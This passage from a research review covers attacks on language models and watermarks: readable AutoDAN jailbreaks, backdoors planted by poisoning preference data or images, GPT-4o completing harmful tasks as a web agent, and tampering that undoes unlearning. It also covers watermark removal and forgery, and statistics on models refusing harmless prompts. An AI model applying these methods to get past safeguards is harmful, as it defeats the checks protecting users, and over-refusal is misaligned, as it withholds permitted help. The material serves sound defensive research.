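AutoDAN was less successful against Llama 2, Meta's open chatbot, which had had heavier safety training. With prompts prepared on one request and GPT-4 as the judge, it succeeded on 35.0% of new requests, against 11.7% for GCG. To reach 35.0%, it had to give more weight to the attack and less to readability; with the usual weighting, success was about 11%. The average perplexity rose to 769, not far below the filter's threshold of 884, and varied a lot between runs, so the filter would probably have caught some of these prompts. Preparing prompts on several requests made the results worse, which Zhu and colleagues thought might be due to a fault in their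 code. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for GCG on the same model, but with 25 training requests and different standing instructions for the chatbot.

All of these models date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how well AutoDAN would work against current ones. The narrower, lasting result is that a filter that detects only improbable text can't stop an attack that can use probable text. Zhu and colleagues left other defences, such as rewording each prompt before it reaches the model, to future work.

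*AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*, by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues (2023), describes a different attack with the same name. Its genetic algorithm starts from a human-written jailbreak, produces many variants, and repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind could often jailbreak Llama 2 with readable prompts, which theirs could not. But such methods depend on human-written prompts, and their results may be less varied.

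### The cost of refusing too much

Defences against jailbreaks also make models refuse some harmless requests. To measure this, An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, adapted AutoDAN to search for readable prompts that make a model refuse rather than comply. They then removed the harmful prompts by hand, leaving questions like "how to kill a mosquito". The resulting test, PHTest, has 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 controversial ones, which a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse.

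Among the 20 models tested, Claude 2.1 was the safest against jailbreaks, but it also refused 70% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. Claude 3 Opus refused 21%. The larger version of Llama 3.1 refused 6%, compared with 27% for the smaller one, but was easier to jailbreak. An and colleagues generated the prompts to provoke refusals in three small open models, so ordinary users would see different rates. The comparison may also be unfair to those three models and others closely related to them.

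They then tested four jailbreak defences on some models. Two of them, Circuit Breakers and a defensive prompt called DPP, raised false refusals considerably, in some cases to about three times the earlier rate. Another defensive prompt, RPO, left the rate about the same, so a defence doesn't have to increase false refusals. Developers can miss an increase if they test a defended model only on mathematics or ordinary conversation, which rarely trigger refusals.

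The problem has persisted in newer models than those tested. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, describe refusals of harmless requests as frequent, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies ways to reduce them by changing the example responses used in safety training.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who can tamper with the training data may not need a jailbreak. Much safety training relies on preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Companies often outsource this work, so a dishonest annotator could mark the worse answer on some prompts. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger phrase to those prompts, and the finished model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

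Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this on DPO, which trains the model directly on the comparisons. The older approach trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning, usually PPO. Earlier research had found that planting a backdoor through PPO required tampering with about 4% of the data. DPO required only 0.5%, or about 212 of 42,537 comparisons.

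Pathmanathan and colleagues needed less poisoned data because they chose which comparisons to tamper with. They first trained a model on clean data to find the comparisons that influenced it most, then tampered with those. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, with GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama 2 model poisoned this way at 0.5% scored 3.42 when triggered. With comparisons picked at random, the score was 2.26 at 0.5% and 3.43 at 4%. An annotator who can't choose the comparisons this way would thus need to poison about as much data as in the PPO research. Using a different model to find the influential comparisons may not help, because those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the two other models tested.

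Without a trigger, poisoning was much harder. Tampering with a well-chosen 25% of the data had about the same effect as tampering with a random 50%, but an attacker who controls that much of the data has little need for a subtle method.

Poisoned images can be harder to spot than poisoned text, which a reader may notice is wrong. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Shadowcast* with models that answer questions about images. To make a model describe junk food as healthy, they took photographs of nutritious meals and wrote accurate captions praising them. They then altered each photograph by at most 8/255, the usual limit for image classifiers, so that the part of the model that processes images represented it much like junk food. A person checking the data sees a healthy meal with a fitting caption, but the model learns to associate the praise with junk food and repeats it to users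 who ask innocent questions.

As few as 50 such pairs were enough in a training set with 3,500 clean ones, or about 1.4% of the data. The number is small partly because the set is small. Pairs prepared on one model also worked on another, and they still worked after image compression. In the other tests, such pairs made a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, confuse two dashboard warning lights, and present video games as good for children's physical health.

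### When the chatbot can click

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser so that it can fill in forms and send messages. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, without disguising them or adding an adversarial string. GPT-4o refused all 30 times as a chatbot, but as a web agent it clearly refused only 16 times, and in 10 runs it completed the harmful task on a mock-up website.

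To find the cause, Chiang and colleagues built the agent up from the chatbot piece by piece. When they put the user's goal in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions, the model failed to refuse in 2 of 30 runs. Having the model choose one action at a time, instead of planning the whole task at once, raised this to 8. Adding a record of earlier actions and the contents of web pages raised it to 14. Each change makes the model's input less like the conversations that make up most of its safety training.

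With only ten requests, different results in a few runs would change the percentages a lot. Results from the mock-up sites may also be misleading. On real websites the agent clearly refused in only 3 of 30 runs, but it completed the harmful task just once, mostly because real pages were too complicated for it, and that protection disappears as agents get better at using websites.

### Tampering as a stricter test

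The attacks on finished models described so far all work through the input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its internals, for example by training it a little more. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project led jointly by Maryland researchers and outsiders, used such changes to test safety. As with photographs, a failed attack proves little, so testers should use stronger attacks than they expect the model to face.

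Che and colleagues took Llama 3 8B and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge from 65 versions of the model, using five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice test correctly. After the best unlearning method, the score fell to 26%, about what guessing would give. The strongest prompt attack raised it only to 28%, but tampering raised it to 66%, so testing with prompt attacks alone would have made the unlearning look successful.

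Sixteen or fewer steps of extra training undid every unlearning method that left the model useful. That is probably too little training to teach the subject from scratch, which suggests that the methods mostly hide knowledge instead of erasing it. One method, TAR, limited the score to 36% after tampering, but its models could barely hold a conversation.

The test is also useful for models that outsiders can't modify. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two extra-training attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and the pattern held in 60 of the 65. A developer can use extra-training attacks to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract, but the exceptions mean it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. Every version came from the same small model, so other models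 may behave differently.

Researchers have since proposed many more defences. *TamperBench* (2026) counts dozens of proposals for making models resist tampering, and offers a common set of attacks and measurements for comparing them. It argues that the problem is urgent because the best open-weight models are only several months behind the closed ones, and the developers of some closed models think those models may be nearing dangerous levels of capability.

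## How reliably can AI-generated images and text be identified?

Safety training limits what a model will produce, but it doesn't help people recognise the model's output afterwards, for example when a realistic picture of a flood that never happened spreads online. One solution is a watermark, a hidden signal that a company puts in every picture its image generator makes so that its own detector can recognise them. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that China requires companies to mark AI-generated content and that the EU's AI Act calls for machine-readable marks. Someone who wants to pass a generated picture off as a photograph will try to remove the watermark without visibly spoiling the picture.

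### Hiding a message and finding it again

Many watermarks are messages with a fixed number of bits. An embedder spreads the message across the picture in changes too faint to notice. A decoder can then read a message out of any picture, marked or not, and the detector flags the picture if enough bits match the original message. An unmarked picture yields more or less random bits, about half of which match by luck. If the message has $n$ bits and the detector requires $\tau$ matches, the false positive rate is

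$$\text{FPR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=\tau}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

With a 100-bit message, requiring 66 matching bits gives a false positive rate of about 0.09%, so the detector still recognises the watermark after an attack has flipped 34 bits. A 30-bit message needs 24 matches to keep the false positive rate below 0.1%, so it can tolerate only six flipped bits.

Requiring fewer matches would catch more damaged watermarks but also flag more unmarked pictures, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The perplexity filter in the AutoDAN tests wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary prompts. In *WAVES*, their stress test for image watermarks, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) allowed a false positive rate of only 0.1%, because wrongly labelling a photograph as machine-made can do harm. Even at that rate, a million unmarked pictures produce 1,000 false alarms. If there are also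 10,000 marked pictures, one flag in eleven is wrong when the detector finds them all, and half are wrong when an attack cuts the detection rate to 10%.

Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a random marked picture a higher score than a random unmarked one. This measure covers all false positive rates, so a detector can do well on it and still miss most marked pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The choice of false positive rate matters a great deal for watermarks that carry short messages. In *WARP*, a later and larger benchmark (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the detection rate for HiDDeN, an early 30-bit watermark, averaged 82% across attacks when the detector could wrongly flag one unmarked picture in ten, but 1% when it could wrongly flag only one in a hundred million.

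### Three watermarks under attack

For WAVES, An, Ding and colleagues took 5,000 unmarked images, with matching prompts, from each of three collections. One contains pictures made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, another contains ordinary photographs, and the third contains pictures made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The main comparison covers three watermarks, which enter the picture at different points:

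- **Tree-Ring**, which Goldstein co-developed, acts at the start. A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern, and Tree-Ring hides a set of rings in that pattern. The detector runs the process backwards and looks for the rings.
- **Stable Signature** acts at the last step, when a component called the decoder turns the model's compressed representation into pixels. Its designers retrain the decoder so that every picture it produces carries the message.
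- **StegaStamp** uses a separate network to add a message to the finished picture. Its designers trained it to survive being photographed from a print or a screen, which makes it sturdy but can leave visible traces.

The 26 attacks belong to three families. Distortions are ordinary edits such as rotation, cropping, blurring and JPEG compression. Regeneration passes the picture through another generative model, which rebuilds much the same scene but may lose the hidden signal. Adversarial attacks add a small perturbation, with a limit that ranges from 2/255 to 8/255, as in the tests of image classifiers. The attacker can't use the real detector, so they compute the perturbation on a stand-in, either an existing image network or a detector they trained themselves.

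Painting an image black would remove its watermark but also destroy the image, so a useful test of an attack has to measure image quality as well as watermark detection. An, Ding and colleagues ran each attack at several strengths and plotted the detection rate against the loss of image quality. They combined eight quality measures, scaling each so that 0.1 and 0.9 marked the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the attacked images. A loss of 0.3 is therefore mild compared with the other attacks in the study, but the number is meaningful only within this study.

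| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Quality loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 0.62–0.65 |
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Blur | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 1.20–1.22 |
| Regeneration, once | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Regeneration, four times | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% | 0.44–0.48 |
| Adversarial, using the generator's encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.23–0.25 |
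| Adversarial, using a detector trained on two users' pictures | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.08–0.14 |

The percentages are detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over all attack strengths. Regeneration erases Stable Signature because it rebuilds the picture with a different decoder, which wasn't trained to embed the message. Tree-Ring's detector first compresses the picture with an encoder, and a small perturbation that disrupts the encoder's output also hides the rings. At full strength, this attack reduced detection to nearly zero.

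The attacker needs the generator's own encoder for that result. When attackers used four other image networks instead, Tree-Ring's average detection rate stayed between 89% and 95%. But the encoder may be public, as DALL·E 3's was, so An, Ding and colleagues advise companies not to use public ones. Attackers who trained their own detector didn't need the encoder, only pictures from two users whose watermarks carried different messages.

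StegaStamp did best overall, but rotating the image by 9 to 45 degrees weakened it badly. The quality scores probably exaggerate how much image quality an attacker loses by rotating. Several of the eight measures compare the two pictures pixel by pixel, and the pixels no longer line up after rotation. Abud and colleagues found that such measures overstate the damage, because the content of the picture survives.

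An, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds and quality measures behind their rankings, and that other watermarks and attacks exist. *WARP* criticises them for evaluating only three watermarks. The main comparison does cover only three, but a supplement to *WAVES* tests two more, and a table in *WARP* itself gives the total as five. Both additional watermarks failed under regeneration. DWT-DCT, an older method used in the commercial version of Stable Diffusion, also failed under most distortions. MBRS, designed to withstand JPEG compression, also failed under rotation, cropping and blurring.

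### Tracing a picture to its user

A company can also hide a different message in each user's images to trace a harmful picture to the account that made it. This is harder than detection, because the decoded message has to be closer to the right user's message than to anyone else's. With a million simulated users, StegaStamp's average accuracy at identifying the user was 76.6% after a single regeneration, compared with a detection rate of 94.3%. Under JPEG compression, Tree-Ring's accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for detection.

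An attacker might also try to make the system attribute a picture to another user. The attack trained on two users' pictures often led the system to identify the wrong user, but rarely the intended one. In a system with 100 users, the attack at full strength led to the intended user for 0.7% of the pictures. An, Ding and colleagues see this as a possible direction for future attacks, but random misidentification would produce a similar rate.

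### When the attacker knows the method

None of the attackers in WAVES knew which watermarking method they faced. Erasing the Invisible, a 2024 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, was inspired by WAVES but also included attackers who knew the method. In the "black-box" track, contestants received 300 marked pictures and no information about the watermarks. In the "beige-box" track, they also learned which method had marked each picture.

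Huang was a lead organiser of the competition, and Maryland students Bang An, Mucong Ding, Tahseen Rabbani and Chenghao Deng led the student side, according to *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* (2025), an article from the AI research institute TRAILS. The competition drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. Ding, An and colleagues reported in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that, on average, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the pictures while keeping the quality high.

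A team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi won both tracks. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the team's attacks, the detectors recognised only 4.3% of the black-box pictures and 3.7% of the beige-box ones, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Half of the beige-box pictures carried a version of StegaStamp. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth-placed team's attack, which removed the mark from all 150 of these pictures.

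In WAVES, no regeneration or adversarial attack had brought StegaStamp's average detection rate below 90%. As with classifiers and robots, the earlier figure depended as much on the strength of the attacks as on the defence. The contestants could submit pictures up to five times a day and see how many watermarks remained. A real attacker would get similar feedback only if the company let the public use its detector.

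### Newer watermarks, and forged ones

Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and no watermark withstood every attack. Newer methods such as PixelSeal and InvisMark hide their messages and withstand ordinary editing better than older ones, but rotation still defeats many designs. Among watermarks added to finished pictures, StegaStamp remained the most robust overall but was also the most visible.

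Better image generators have made regeneration a stronger attack too. Attacks based on FLUX, a newer generator than the one used in WAVES, reduced detection towards zero for the great majority of watermarks added to finished pictures. The rebuilt pictures differed noticeably from the originals but scored near the top for visual quality, so the attack suits someone who wants a convincing picture and doesn't need an exact copy.

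Gaussian Shading and MaXsive held up much better. Both hide their signal in the starting noise, as Tree-Ring does. Abud and colleagues conclude that only built-in watermarks reliably survive regeneration, so companies should build the watermark into the generator wherever possible. In WAVES, however, regeneration almost completely erased Stable Signature, which is also built in, so the conclusion can't hold for every built-in design. Whether a watermark survives seems to depend more on where the signal enters the generation process than on whether it is built in.

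*WARP* also covers what happens when someone adds a second watermark, which WAVES did not. A news agency might do this innocently to a picture that already carries an image generator's watermark. Most watermarks added to finished pictures survived when the second came from a different method, but applying the same method twice usually erased the first message. Watermarks made with a secret key could survive if the second used a different key.

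A watermark has to resist forgery as well as removal. Cao and colleagues distinguish robustness, which concerns removal, from security, which includes preventing forgery. Someone who can forge a generator's watermark could add it to a genuine photograph to make it look fake, or add a trusted source's watermark to a manipulated picture. A detector's false positive rate of 0.1% does not protect against this, because that rate applies to images that nobody has deliberately altered.

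In the one small forgery test in WAVES, An, Ding and colleagues tried and failed to add a Tree-Ring mark to clean pictures. Their attack could remove the mark by disturbing the encoder's output in almost any way, but forging it required reproducing one exact pattern, so the failure shows only that this attack was too imprecise. Two newer attacks in *WARP* can both forge and remove marks using only a single marked picture, but the benchmark measures only removal.

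### Detecting text without a watermark

A watermark identifies only images or text from companies that use one. A detector for other text has to rely on differences between how people and models write. The conclusions of two papers from Maryland seem to conflict on whether this can work.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit that applies to every possible detector. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between human and machine text, meaning the largest gap between the chance that a machine's text falls in some set and the chance that a person's text does. A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate $x$ by at most $d$. The area under the ROC curve therefore satisfies

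$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \int_0^1 \min(x+d,\,1)\,dx \;=\; \frac12 + d - \frac{d^2}{2}.$$

If $d$ is 0.1, the area is at most 0.595, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would catch at most 10.1% of machine-written texts. The proof applies to any detector, but it doesn't show that $d$ is small. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that $d$ will shrink as models get better at imitating people. They also showed that repeatedly paraphrasing a text could defeat several existing detectors, including a watermark detector.

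Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, including Huang, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2024) that a detector often has more than one sample to work with. If the samples all come from the same source and are independent, the distance between a collection of human samples and a collection of machine samples approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance for a single sample, so a model ten times closer to human writing requires about a hundred times as many.

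Suppose a model puts a comma in 55% of its sentences and people do so in 45% of theirs, with no other difference between them. For a single sentence, $d$ is 0.1, and the detector can do little better than guess. If it counts how many of 100 independent sentences contain a comma, it could catch about 13% of machine-written samples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 500 sentences, it could catch about 92% at the same rate.

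Both results hold because they concern distances between different things. If we treat the 500 sentences as one long text, its distance is close to 1, and the formula of Sadasivan and colleagues allows nearly perfect detection. If the distance for a single sentence were exactly zero, adding more sentences would not help detection, and Chakraborty and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

Researchers still disagree about how often the favourable conditions occur. An account that has posted hundreds of messages offers many samples, although the detector must still assume that one source wrote them all. A short school essay offers few, and they aren't independent because its sentences share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent samples, though a detector generally needs more of these. In their experiments, detection improved as passages got longer. But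 the theory describes the best possible detector, which knows exactly how human and AI-generated writing differ, while a real detector has to learn this from examples. Paraphrasing can also change the differences it has learned.

### Text watermarks and copyright

A text watermark gets around the first limit by deliberately making machine text differ from human text. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at Maryland introduced a common design in 2023. At each step, a secret rule splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. The detector then counts the green tokens.

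In *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation and Hide Training Data?*, Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2025) found that watermarking also makes a model much less likely to reproduce copyrighted text it has memorised, because the next word of the passage is often on the red list of words the watermark discourages.

Suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly between green and red tokens. A watermark that multiplies the weight of green tokens by 7.4 lowers the correct token's probability to 0.68 if that token is red and raises it to 0.94 if it is green. For a passage of 20 tokens, half of them red, the chance that the model copies it exactly drops from about 12% to about 1%. The calculation covers only word-for-word copying, and a close paraphrase could still infringe copyright.

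The watermark also makes it harder to find out whether a company trained its model on a particular book. Tests for this, called membership inference attacks, often check the probability the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher for passages it was trained on. The watermark shifts those probabilities regardless of the training data, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that this made the tests less accurate. They improved one recent test by correcting for the watermark, but the correction depends on a secret rule that an author who suspects a company of using their book may not know.
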